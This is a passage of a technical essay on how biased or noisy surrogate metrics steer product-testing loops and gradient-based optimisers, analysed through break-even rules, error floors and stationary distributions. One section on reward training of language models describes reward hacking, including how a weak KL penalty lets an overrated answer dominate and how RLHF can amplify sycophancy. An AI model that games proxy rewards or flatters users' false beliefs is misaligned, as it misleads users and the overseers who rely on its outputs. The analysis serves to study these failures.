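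A company cannot discover μ by watching the loop settle, because the setting fluctuates around μ just as it would around the true optimum, and the surrogate is as high as the noise allows. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem with a model trained to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones in chest X-rays. They chose training images in which the beam had passed from front to back for every enlarged heart and from back to front for every normal one. The diagnoses used as training labels were all correct. Training went smoothly, and the model scored 97.9% on validation images with the same pattern, but only about 40% on images with the pattern reversed. Because the researchers made the association perfect, the experiment shows that smooth training can hide this type of error, but not how often it does.

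### How large an offset is worth accepting

A company that can measure the true objective, but only noisily, has a choice between the two metrics. The surrogate gives the better final state if

μ² + α/(2γθ) < α/(2θ)

which rearranges to Ting and Hung's break-even rule:

μ² < (α/2θ)(1 − 1/γ)

In the base example, α/(2θ) is about 24.2, so a surrogate that doubles the signal-to-noise ratio is worth using in the long run if its optimum lies within about 3.5 notches of the true one. In the illustration with two groups of customers, a cap that doubled the ratio would meet this condition if it hid half of the large customers' response, but not if it hid all of it.

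Extra precision soon adds little to the offset that can be tolerated. A 25% improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio justifies an offset of up to 2.2 notches, and a tenfold improvement justifies up to 4.7. Even a surrogate with no noise could justify only 4.9, because 1 − 1/γ can never exceed 1. This limit is √(α/2θ), the standard deviation of the unbiased system's limiting distribution. If the surrogate's optimum is further than this from the true one, no gain in precision can make up for it.

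The ceiling therefore depends on how good the alternative is. If the true objective were four times as noisy, θ would be a quarter as large and the ceiling would double to 9.8 notches. If the company cannot measure the true objective at all, it can only compare surrogates with one another, and the one with the smallest μ² + α/(2γθ) will leave the product in the best final state.

### The surrogate's early lead

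The break-even rule concerns only the final state, which may be thousands of tests away. A surrogate that fails the rule can still be the better choice for a long time, because it moves the product toward the optimum faster.

Suppose γ = 2 and μ = 6. The product starts 30 notches above the true optimum, so the surrogate's optimum lies between the starting point and the true one. The offset of six exceeds the ceiling of 4.9, so the surrogate eventually does worse than the unbiased metric. Its final gap is 0.24, twice the unbiased metric's 0.12. The table shows the expected shortfall along the way for both metrics, and for a surrogate whose optimum lies six notches below the true one.

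| Tests completed | Unbiased metric | Surrogate peaking 6 notches above the optimum | Surrogate peaking 6 notches below the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 500 | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| 870 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1,500 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Long run | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The surrogate with μ = 6 leads until about test 1,530. A team running a hundred tests a year on this setting would do better with it for fifteen years, while a team running a thousand should switch after about eighteen months.

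These figures assume that both kinds of test take equally long, but surrogates often give an answer sooner. If the surrogate's tests were four times as fast, its early lead would be much larger but would not last much longer. The surrogate would settle early at a gap of 0.24, and the unbiased metric would catch up after about 1,750 of its own tests instead of 1,530.

### Overshooting the true optimum

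With the surrogate's optimum at μ = −6, the product has to pass the true optimum on its way there. The average setting reaches zero when

e^(−γθt) = 6/36

which happens after about 870 tests. At that point the only remaining loss comes from the scatter of settings around the average, and the expected shortfall is 0.06, half the unbiased metric's final gap. From then on the true objective declines, and the shortfall grows to 0.24. The unbiased metric overtakes this surrogate after about 1,930 tests.

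The surrogate keeps improving throughout. By test 870 it has made about 97% of its eventual gain, and the true objective gets worse while the surrogate makes the last 3%. A constant offset is therefore enough to produce the rise and fall associated with Goodhart's law, even if nobody games the metric and neither parabola changes. The two measures agree until the product reaches the stretch between their peaks, which in the earlier example was between three and seven notifications.

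In this run the true objective gains about 4.4 and then loses only 0.18, but the loss matters more for a product that is already good. If the setting started five notches above the true optimum, the expected shortfall would rise from 0.125 at the start to 0.24 at the end, so the programme of tests would have made the product worse.

The small-effect approximation is rough early in this run. The product starts 36 notches from the surrogate's optimum, where a good proposal has a measured effect of about 0.7 standard errors. With the exact launch probabilities, the product initially moves about 13% faster than the formula implies, and its random movement is almost double. Both differences shrink as the product approaches the surrogate's optimum. With the exact probabilities, the turning point comes at about test 840 instead of about test 870, and the shortfall there is still about 0.06.

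In the base example, an offset of the same size on the near side never causes a fall, so an imperfect surrogate need not produce a rise followed by a fall. Under the formulas, the expected shortfall changes direction at most once, because it is a quadratic function of e^(−γθt). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves a comparable result for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. As n grows, the average true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then rise.

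The offset model can produce all four. With γ = 2 and μ = 6, a product that starts at 30 improves steadily, and one that starts at −30 improves, then declines. One that starts at 3, between the two peaks, declines from the first test. One that starts at 7 gets slightly worse while noise spreads the settings out, then recovers as the average moves towards 6.

How often the true reward rises and then falls depends on where the optimisation starts and how the surrogate differs from the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained simulated agents in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They built each proxy by mixing the true reward with a randomly chosen second reward, and optimised it with increasing force. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on the environments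 and mixtures they chose, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

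## Why bias comes to outweigh variance as optimisation proceeds

If a surrogate is exactly as precise as the true objective, so that γ = 1, the losses from its offset and from noise add up to

gap = rμ²/2 + (σ/4) × α/φ(c)

Ting and Hung suggest that surrogates for highly optimised systems may need to favour low bias over low variance. They base this on the shapes of the two terms. A stronger argument is that extra effort usually reduces only the noise. Optimising harder also sometimes magnifies the effect of a given error.

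### Quadratic and linear losses

Doubling the offset μ quadruples the loss from bias, while doubling the standard error σ only doubles the loss from noise. Ting and Hung conclude that bias can be considered more important.

However, we cannot tell from the shapes which loss is larger. The loss from an offset grows with the square of the offset, so a small offset causes very little loss. In the base example, an offset of half a notch causes a loss of 0.00125, about 1% of the 0.121 lost to noise. The offset would have to reach 4.9 notches for the two losses to be equal.

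The two quantities also have different units. The offset is a number of notches and the standard error is an amount of the metric, so there is no obvious way to compare an increase in one with an increase in the other. If we express both errors in notches, the difference in shape disappears. Let s be the standard deviation of the limiting distribution. Then

gap = (r/2)(μ² + s²)

and both losses are quadratic. The noise loss is linear in σ only because s² is proportional to σ. Doubling the noise in every test widens the final spread by just 41%.

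Nor do the shapes explain why bias should matter more as time passes. Suppose that the setting starts at the true optimum and that the company uses a surrogate with μ = 3. The bias draws the setting away from the optimum while the noise spreads it out. From the formulas for the mean and variance,

bias loss / noise loss = (μ²/s²) × tanh(θt/2)

The ratio rises from 2% after 100 tests to 17% after 970, because moves in the same direction add up while random moves partly cancel. If the company keeps running the same kind of test with the same threshold, the ratio never exceeds 37%, so noise remains the larger problem.

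### More data removes only the noise

The balance changes when the company makes its tests more precise. The table shows the final losses for μ = 3 as the number of users in each test grows, with the threshold fixed at 1.645.

| Users per test, relative to the base example | Loss from bias | Loss from noise | Share of the gap due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.121 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 43% |
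| 16 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.012 | 79% |

The noise and bias losses are equal when each test has about seven times as many users as in the base example. A stricter threshold also increases bias's share of the total loss. Raising c to 3 lowers the noise loss from 0.121 to 0.076 and leaves the bias loss at 0.045. If a company follows Ting and Hung's advice for mature products, the offset will therefore account for a growing share of its remaining loss.

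Larger tests reduce noise less in a loop of launches than in a single estimate. Quadrupling the number of users cuts the variance of one test result to a quarter but only halves the noise loss in the loop. This is because larger tests strengthen the pull towards the centre, but useless changes still pass with probability α. Bias therefore takes longer to become the main problem in the loop than when a company repeats one test and averages the results.

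### Step sizes and error floors

Ajalloeian and Stich prove a general version of this argument for stochastic gradient descent. Each step moves the parameters by the step size η times the estimated slope. As before, the squared bias of the estimate is at most m × (true slope)² + ζ², and its noise has variance at most v.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the objective. The slope cannot change by more than L per unit of distance, and the squared slope is always at least 2r times the gap. (For a parabola, L and r both equal the curvature.) If η is at most 1/L, then after t steps

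expected gap ≤ (1 − ηr(1 − m))^t × starting gap + ηLv/(2r(1 − m)) + ζ²/(2r(1 − m))

The first term decays as training continues. The second is a floor due to noise, and the third is a floor due to bias. Only the noise floor contains the step size.

In each step, the pull towards the optimum removes at least a fraction ηr(1 − m) of the gap, while noise adds at most η²Lv/2 and additive bias adds at most ηζ²/2. Halving the step size η halves both the pull and the bias term, so the level at which they balance stays the same. It divides the noise term by four, so the noise floor halves. Once the noise floor and what remains of the initial gap are well below the bias floor, taking more steps or smaller ones achieves little.

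Ajalloeian and Stich checked the floors on a least-squares problem with ten parameters and a step size of 0.01. They added a constant error of 0.001 or 0.1 to the slope, with and without random noise. A small error affected the final level only in the runs without noise. In the noisy runs, the noise floor hid it, and only a large error determined where the method stopped. A team that sees no harm from a bias may therefore have tests too noisy to reveal it.

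The proportional part of the bias corresponds roughly to attenuation. If the method always receives half the true slope, m is ¼ and ζ is zero. Computer scientists accept this type of error when many machines train one model together, because each machine saves communication by sending only part of its slope estimate, such as the largest tenth of the components. In the ten-parameter problem, this kind of compression slowed the method but did not change the level it could reach.

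Ajalloeian and Stich also trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, keeping only 1% of the gradient's components at each step. When they kept the largest 1%, the training error eventually reached the same level as in ordinary training. Keeping a random 1% slowed training much more. Unlike a launch loop, gradient descent has no threshold measured in standard errors, so a smaller estimated slope directly produces a smaller move.

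The additive part, which corresponds to an offset, does the most damage where the objective flattens out. Ajalloeian and Stich's example of a system that never settles uses the Huber loss, which equals |x| when x is more than 1 from zero and follows a parabola in between. They subtract 2 from every slope. Starting above 1 with a step size of 0.1, x moves 0.1 further from the optimum at every step, so after 1,000 steps its distance from the optimum and the loss have both risen by 100. Smaller steps only delay this. A company would have the same problem if its surrogate always gave a higher score for one more notification a week.

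Many training methods shrink their steps over time, which removes the noise floor altogether. Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, study this case. They ran Adagrad, a common method that adjusts its steps to the slopes it has already seen, on another ten-parameter least-squares problem. At step n they added a bias of n^(−a), and their bound on the loss was of order

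n^(−1/2) + n^(−2a)

When a was zero, the bias was constant and its effect never vanished. When a was ¼, the loss fell as fast as it did without any bias, and making the bias shrink faster brought no significant benefit. The bias has to shrink at least as fast as the other errors, but it doesn't have to be zero.

Some biases can shrink in this way. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) distinguishes errors of fixed size from biases that can be reduced to zero, for example by collecting more data. The bias from a spending cap is of the second type if the company raises the cap as its tests grow, as Wang and Burke's simulations suggest it should.

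A better calculation can also help. When an algorithm fills in missing data, errors in the filled-in values bias the slope. *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026) shows that this bias is of the same order as the missing fraction p, which leaves a floor of order p². The paper's remedy is to deliberately remove more data and extrapolate back from the effect, which reduces the bias to order p² and the floor to order p⁴. With a tenth of the data missing, the floor falls from about 0.01 to 0.0001, ignoring constants. Effort can therefore reduce bias if it goes into changing the measurement, since repeating the same measurement only removes noise.

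### Harder optimisation magnifies errors

The remaining argument concerns the odds of finding the system in one state instead of another. In the long run, many noisy processes visit each state with a density proportional to

exp(value/T)

where T, which physicists call the temperature, measures how loosely the process follows the objective. At a high temperature it wanders among good and bad states, and at a low one it stays close to the best.

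When effects are small compared with the noise, the launch loop behaves this way for an objective of any shape. Its temperature is σα/(2φ(c)), which is 0.24 in the base example. Larger tests and stricter thresholds lower this temperature.

*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent has a similar long-run distribution on objectives with many peaks and valleys. If the noise is normal with the same variance v everywhere, the temperature is ηv/2 for a small step size η. Since v is inversely proportional to the number of training examples in each step, the temperature is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, which agrees with the rule in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025).

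Suppose the surrogate overrates one state by b. Its density changes from exp(value/T) to exp((value + b)/T), so its odds against any correctly rated state rise by a factor of exp(b/T). The same error of b = 0.1 gives a factor of 1.1 at T = 1, 2.7 at T = 0.1, and about 22,000 at T = 0.01. In the launch loop, a hundred times as many users per test would raise the factor from 1.5 to about 62.

But a lower temperature also magnifies true differences. For example, a product might have two possible designs, A and B, where B is truly worse by 0.05 but the surrogate overrates it by 0.1. The table shows how often the process would be at B in the long run.

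| Temperature T | Time at B with a correct metric | Time at B with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| 0.1 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Optimising harder nearly eliminates whichever design the metric scores lower, and here the error makes that the better design. This happens only when the error is larger than the true difference between the designs. If B were truly worse by 0.2, the same error would not reverse the ranking, and B's share would fall from 47.5% at T = 1 to less than 0.01% at T = 0.01. At the lower temperature, the error would still multiply B's odds by 22,000, but the true difference would divide them by about 500 million.

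A small offset on a parabola is a milder case. If the surrogate and the true objective have the same curvature, the error is a straight line with slope rμ. As the temperature falls, this error multiplies the odds of high settings by a larger factor, but the distribution also narrows, and the two effects cancel so that the centre stays at μ. The narrowing, however, makes the setting more likely to be above the true optimum. With μ = 3, the probability rises from 73% in the base example to 97% with a hundred times as many users per test.

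Dalalyan and Karagulyan (2017), in *User-friendly guarantees for the Langevin Monte Carlo with inaccurate gradient*, prove a result that covers many parameters at once. Langevin Monte Carlo is a method for drawing random samples from a distribution of the exponential form. It takes gradient steps and deliberately adds random movement to each one. Dalalyan and Karagulyan assume that the curvature lies between r and L everywhere, so there is only one peak. For d parameters, they let the slope estimates have a bias of size up to δ√d and a noise variance of up to vd. For sufficiently small steps, the distribution after t steps differs from the intended one by at most

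(1 − ηr)^t × starting distance + 1.65(L/r)√(ηd) + δ√d/r + v√(ηd)/(1.65L + √(rv))

The distance here is the smallest root-mean-square distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The first term decays with the number of steps. The second comes from the finite step length and the fourth from noise in the slope, and both vanish as η shrinks. The third comes from bias and contains neither η nor t.

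For the one-parameter parabola, where the slope error is rμ, the bias term is exactly μ at every temperature. The objective is divided by T, so lowering T enlarges δ and r by the same factor and leaves δ/r unchanged. Under these assumptions, a bias in the slope can move the distribution only a limited distance, however hard the system optimises. A small error can have a much larger effect when the objective has several separate peaks or a long flat stretch.

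A system with several peaks may not run long enough to reach its long-run odds of being at each one. In Azizian and colleagues' analysis, the chance of moving from one valley to another falls exponentially as the step size shrinks. In the launch loop, a dip of depth D between two peaks multiplies the crossing time by roughly exp(D/T). For a dip of 0.5, this factor is about 8 in the base example and about 900 million with a hundred times as many users. A very precise loop would probably stay at whichever peak it reached first.

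### The same formula in reward training

The exponential form also appears in the training of language models by reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Here it is the average, over answers from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under that model and its probability under the starting model. It is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

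The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward/β)

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Call this distribution q* and let Z be the sum that makes its probabilities add up to one. Substituting the definition of q* shows that, for any model q,

average reward − β × KL(q from the starting model) = β log Z − β × KL(q from q*)

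The first term on the right is the same for every q. The second is zero when q equals q* and negative otherwise, so q* is the unique best choice. Dymetman traces the formula to statistical physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

The coefficient β acts as the temperature, so a reward error of b multiplies an answer's odds by exp(b/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak penalty, such as β = 0.001, the optimum concentrates on effectively a single solution. At that setting, an error of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000.

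An overrated answer can stay rare until the penalty gets weak enough. Suppose the starting model gives a certain wrong answer once in a million attempts, and the checker overrates that answer by 0.1 while scoring all other answers equally. At β = 0.1, the optimal model still gives the wrong answer only about three times in a million. The rate rises to 2% at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.005 the model gives that answer nearly always.

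The penalty can even determine whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses rewards based on people's preferences.) They prove that sycophancy increases exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(reward/β) among the starting model's answers. When the penalty is strong, the direction of change depends on whether sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers have the higher average reward, but when it is weak, a few answers with extreme rewards can determine the direction.

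Suppose that half of a model's answers are sycophantic and half are honest corrections. One in a hundred sycophantic answers scores 1 and the rest score 0, while every correction scores 0.1, so corrections have a much higher average score. Under gentle optimisation (β = 1), the optimal model is sycophantic 48% of the time, slightly less than the original 50%. This share rises to 99% under stronger optimisation (β = 0.1). A developer who tested only gentle optimisation would conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

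These calculations describe the optimum, which training may not reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a standard method that gradually adjusts the model to increase its expected reward. If two reward functions differ only on answers that the model is unlikely to give at the start, training on either one for a limited time produces nearly the same model. The model rarely gives those answers, so their rewards have little influence on it. The once-in-a-million answer could therefore remain rare, even with a penalty so weak that the optimal model would nearly always give it.

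The size of the errors also limits the damage. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, if all errors lie within a range of width M, training can change the average difference between proxy and true reward by at most

M × √(KL/2)

With M = 0.1, a model at a KL of 0.02 from its starting point can have gained at most 0.01 more in proxy reward than in true reward. At a KL of 0.5 the limit is 0.05, and at any KL it is no more than 0.1, because the errors span no more than that. The odds can therefore shift by a factor of 22,000 towards an overrated behaviour with a modest loss of true reward. That shift may still be unacceptable if the behaviour is harmful in ways that the average reward does not capture.

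### When a biased source is still worth using

A company with a limited number of tests may never reach the stage at which bias dominates. A surrogate can do better than the true objective early on, even if it is no more precise. After 500 tests in the base example, an equally noisy surrogate with μ = −3 leaves a shortfall of 1.47, compared with 1.68 for the unbiased metric, because its peak is more distant and pulls more strongly. With μ = 3 the pull is weaker and the shortfall is 1.91. In the long run both surrogates leave a gap of 0.166, compared with 0.121 for the unbiased metric.

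This suggests using cheap, biased measurements first and paying for better ones later. Gupta and Li (2026), in *When is a better LLM worth paying for?*, tested such a policy on data about job candidates. They blanked out 10% of the entries at random and had nine combinations of language model and prompt fill them in. They then trained a simple regression model on the completed data to predict the candidates' programming scores.

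The cheapest combination cost $0.17 to fill in the data set once and had an estimated bias of 3.95. The least biased one, which averaged the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, cost $4.58 and had an estimated bias of 1.86. The policy divides training into stages, each of which reduces the remaining distance to the optimum by a constant factor. Among the sources whose bias is small enough for that reduction, each stage uses the one that achieves it at the lowest total cost. The policy started with two prompts for the small model GPT-5.4 Nano, moved on to GPT-5.6 Luna, and used the Claude average only at the end. The run reached the same accuracy as using the Claude average throughout, for about $72 instead of about $240.

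The policy requires knowing how biased each source is, and price was not a reliable guide to bias in this experiment. Sonnet cost more than twice as much as Haiku but led to the same regression loss. For cases where the biases are unknown, Gupta and Li propose occasionally checking progress against a trusted estimate of the slope and dropping sources that fail the check. Even the best source left some error that training could not remove. The regression loss was 3,581 with the Claude average and 3,722 with the cheapest combination, compared with 3,354 with the original data.

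Switching sources does not always save so much. *Wall-Clock Complexity for Zeroth-Order Optimization with Tunable Oracle Fidelity* (2026) considers an optimiser that can choose more accurate measurements at any step, where the time a measurement takes rises as a power of its accuracy. The best schedule of accuracies is never fundamentally slower than a fixed accuracy, but it is faster only by a constant factor unless errors at a few steps matter far more than errors at the others. The 70% saving in the hiring experiment may be a constant-factor gain of this type, which is still valuable in practice.

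A biased surrogate can also be better in the long run, if its offset is below the break-even point. In the base example, a surrogate with μ = 3 that doubles the signal-to-noise ratio ends with a gap of 0.106, compared with 0.121 for the unbiased metric. But the break-even point falls as tests become more precise. Once every test has about 1.8 times as many users, the two metrics do equally well. With four times as many, the surrogate's gap is 0.075 and the unbiased metric's is 0.061, so a company that enlarges its tests may have to replace a surrogate that used to be the better choice.

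## How an unbiased metric can still lead to the wrong final state

A biased but more precise metric can leave a product in a better state than an unbiased one. Ting and Hung therefore call the notion that "unbiasedness means correctness", meaning that a system with an unbiased metric will end up in the right place, incomplete. The notion also has a weakness that doesn't appear in their model.

An unbiased metric gives measurements that are right on average, but noise keeps the setting moving, so the system may not end at the optimum. The limiting distribution is guaranteed to be centred there only if the parabola is symmetrical and the noise is even, as mentioned earlier, and each test's error is independent of the others. Otherwise, the average setting can be wrong although no measurement is biased.

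### When the objective is steeper on one side

Suppose sending too many notifications harms a product more than sending too few. In the launch model, let the curvature r be 0.01 above the optimum and 0.0025 below it, with everything else as in the base example. The long-run density is still proportional to exp(value/T), with T = 0.24, so it consists of two half bell curves that meet at the optimum, with standard deviations of 4.9 notches above it and 9.8 below. The product spends two thirds of its time below the optimum, and its average setting is 3.9 notches too low.

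This shift leaves the company no worse off. The gap is still 0.12 because the product makes its larger errors on the side where errors do little harm.

For stochastic gradient descent, a short calculation gives the size of the shift. Let f(x) be the shortfall of the true objective below its maximum, with the optimum at x = 0. At each step the method measures the slope f′(x) with an independent error that has mean zero and variance σ², and moves to

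new x = x − η(f′(x) + error)

Once the system has reached its limiting distribution, the average of x stays the same from one step to the next. The errors average to zero, so the average slope must be zero too. On a parabola the slope is proportional to x, so the average of x is also zero. On other smooth curves, the slope near the optimum is

f′(x) ≈ f″x + f‴x²/2

where f″ is the curvature at the optimum and f‴ is the rate at which the curvature changes. Setting the average of this expression to zero gives

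average x ≈ −f‴s²/(2f″)

where s² is the average squared distance from the optimum. Each step removes a fraction of about 2ηf″ of this squared distance, and noise adds η²σ². The two balance when s² = ησ²/(2f″), so

average x ≈ −f‴ησ²/(4f″²)

If the curve gets steeper to the right, the system settles on average to the left of the optimum. With f″ = f‴ = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the average is 0.025 below the optimum, while x typically varies by about 0.22. The shift accounts for about 1% of the mean squared distance, so it hardly matters for a system that stops at its latest value.

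Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove the general result for many parameters. They assume that the objective is smooth, that its curvature never falls below some positive level, and that the errors are independent. The average state is then the optimum plus a constant times η, with a remainder of order η². (The formula in their theorem lacks a factor of −1/2 that follows from the proof. The formula above includes it.)

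### Averaging and extrapolation

The shift matters more when people average successive values of x, a common way to reduce noise. Averaging k values reduces the random error to about σ/(f″√k), but the average still converges to the centre of the limiting distribution, which is shifted away from the optimum. In the example, the random error falls to the size of the shift after about 1,600 steps, and running longer than that brings little improvement.

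Dieuleveut and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with ten million simulated observations. Halving the step size η reduced the level at which the error stopped falling to about half without averaging and about a quarter with averaging. Both results agree with the theory, in which the spread contributes an error proportional to η and the shift contributes one proportional to η².

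Since the shift is nearly proportional to the step size, two runs with different step sizes can cancel most of it. In the example, a run with η = 0.1 averages −0.025 and a run with η = 0.2 averages about −0.05, so twice the first average minus the second is about zero. This method, Richardson-Romberg extrapolation, leaves an error of order η². In the logistic regression experiments, its error levelled off much lower than that of ordinary averaging.

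A third run can cancel the η² term as well. Dieuleveut and colleagues used step sizes of η, 2η and 4η, with weights of 8/3, −2 and 1/3, and the error was still falling when the data ran out. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove that the error left after cancelling both terms is at most of order η^(5/2). They also show how to compute confidence intervals for the corrected estimate as the data arrive.

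Extrapolation can increase the random error. If the two runs use separate data, the main part of the variance is 2² + 1² = 5 times that of a single average. Sheshukova, Belomestny and colleagues (2024) show in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* that using the same data for both runs avoids this. The main random error is then the same in both averages, so doubling one and subtracting the other leaves it unchanged. Their numerical test confirms the predicted size of the smaller random errors that remain. It doesn't test whether extrapolation removes a shift, because the curve they chose, x² + cos x, is symmetrical about its minimum and so produces no shift.

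The method also needs a smooth objective. If the curvature jumps at the optimum, as in the notification example, the shift in gradient descent is proportional to √η instead of η, so the two-run formula leaves 59% of the shift uncorrected.

### When one side is noisier

Uneven noise can also move the centre of a launch loop. One extension of Ting and Hung's model keeps the symmetrical parabola of the base example but sets the standard error to 1 below the optimum and 2 above it. The standard error might be larger above the optimum if extra notifications made users' behaviour more erratic.

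The threshold is a fixed number of standard errors, so a useless change passes 5% of the time on both sides of the optimum and the random movement is equally strong. But good changes are harder to recognise above the optimum, where the metric is noisier. Five notches above, the company launches 5.3% of good proposals and 4.7% of bad ones, compared with 5.5% and 4.5% five notches below. The pull towards the optimum is therefore about half as strong from above as from below.

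The long-run standard deviation is 4.9 notches below the optimum and √2 times as large, 7.0, above it. The system spends √2/(1 + √2), or about 59%, of its time on the noisier side. Its average setting is

√(2/π) × (7.0 − 4.9) ≈ 1.6 notches too high

A rule that requires a fixed measured gain makes this worse. If the company launches any change with a measured gain above 1.645, whatever the standard error, useless changes pass 21% of the time on the noisier side. The system spends 63% of its time on that side, and the average setting is 2.9 notches too high.

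When the threshold is measured in standard errors, the uneven noise leaves a gap of 0.19. A surrogate with a standard error of 1 on both sides and an offset of μ = 3 would leave a gap of 0.17. Its average setting would be further from the optimum, but the product would be slightly better because the setting would vary less. The company could do even better by keeping the unbiased metric and running each test until it reached a standard error of 1. This would need four times as many users on the noisier side, but it would remove the shift, and the company would not have to know where the optimum is.

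Uneven noise affects gradient descent differently from a launch rule. Dieuleveut and colleagues prove that on a parabola, the average position of gradient descent stays exactly at the optimum, even if the noise varies with position. Each move is proportional to the measured slope, so the average move depends only on the true slope. With small steps and twice as much noise above the optimum as below, the system would spend two thirds of its time on the quieter side. But it would wander twice as far on the noisier side, so its average position would remain at the optimum. A launch rule converts each measurement into a yes or a no, so extra noise weakens the average move instead of averaging out.

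### When errors come in runs

Errors in successive measurements can be correlated. A holiday can affect several tests in a row, and a learning agent's next situation usually resembles its last one. Measurements can then be right on average over a long period but wrong in the same direction for a while.

Suppose two kinds of day are equally common. On steep days the measured slope is 1.5x − 0.5, which is zero at x = 1/3. On shallow days it is 0.5x + 0.5, which is zero at x = −1. The average slope is x, so the overall optimum is at x = 0. Gradient descent takes one step a day with η = 0.01.

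If the kind of day is random each time, the average of x is exactly zero. If each day has a 75% chance of being the same kind as the day before, the average is −0.0025. At 95%, it is −0.021. x moves towards −1 during a long run of shallow days, but only towards 1/3 during a long run of steep days. If the runs were long enough for x to reach these values each time, the average would be −1/3.

In *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes*, Huo, Chen and Xie (2022) prove that this shift is proportional to the step size, apart from smaller terms, even when the objective is a parabola. For a broad class of data sources, the shift is also roughly proportional to how long past data continue to influence new data. Averaging doesn't remove the shift, but extrapolation reduces it. The results also apply to temporal-difference learning, a standard method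 for estimating an agent's future rewards from successive experiences. In *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, Allmeier and Gast (2024) find that the shift is also proportional to the step size, apart from smaller terms, for nonlinear updates.

Many algorithms adjust two sets of parameters at different speeds, and for these it may not be enough to shrink one step size. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, study this case, and allow the noise to depend on the current parameters, as it does when an agent's behaviour determines what data it sees. For a fast step size η₁ and a slow step size η₂, they bound both the shift and the mean squared error by a quantity of order

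η₁ + η₂²/η₁²

With η₁ = 0.01, the two terms are equal at η₂ = 0.001. Making the slow steps smaller than that doesn't improve the order of the bound, and Lamouri and colleagues give examples in which errors of order η₁ remain. Shrinking both step sizes in proportion leaves the second term unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio. The whole bound goes to zero only if η₁ goes to zero and η₂ does so faster.

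### Flat optima and broad peaks

Some objectives are flatter than a parabola near the optimum. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, consider shortfalls that grow like |x|^m, where m = 2 is the parabola and larger values are flatter. They prove that for small steps the width of the limiting distribution is proportional to

η^(1/m)

To halve the width, the step size must be 4 times smaller on a parabola and 16 times smaller when m = 4. Settling then takes about 4 times as many steps on a parabola, while the balance between pull and noise implies about 64 times as many when m = 4. The limiting distribution is no longer a bell curve when m is above 2. For m = 4, it has a broader top and thinner tails.

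Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that estimates a median. At each step it draws two observations, then raises its estimate slightly if both are higher, lowers it if both are lower, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If few observations lie near the median, the pull towards it is very weak nearby and the optimum is flat. The researchers calculated the limiting distribution exactly for a range of step sizes, and its width followed the predicted powers of η.

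In a related calculation they let observations above or below the median come in runs, without changing their overall distribution. If the correlation between neighbours is ρ, the runs multiply the effective variance of the noise by

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

This factor is 3 for ρ = 0.5 and 19 for ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, the limiting distribution is therefore about 4.4 times as wide on a parabola and about twice as wide when m = 4.

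A flat optimum lets the parameter wander far, but it also makes wandering cheap. For a shortfall of |x|^m/m, the average loss with small steps and independent noise is about ησ²/(2m), so with the same noise and step size it is half as large for m = 4 as for a parabola. Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime*, prove that the gap is at most proportional to η for any convex objective that rises steeply enough far from the optimum, however flat it is near the optimum. (A convex objective here is one whose shortfall curve has no separate valleys.)

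When the objective has several peaks, the losses can be larger. Without assumptions about the objective's shape near its peaks and valleys, Yu and colleagues can only bound the distance from the optimum by a constant that doesn't shrink with η. The bound doesn't prove that small steps fail, but an unbiased system can favour the wrong peak when the noise is large.

Suppose that the best version of a product has a narrow peak with curvature 0.04, and that another version is worse by 0.2 but has a broad peak with curvature 0.0025. In the launch loop, the long-run ratio of time near the broad peak to time near the narrow one is

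√(0.04/0.0025) × exp(−0.2/T)

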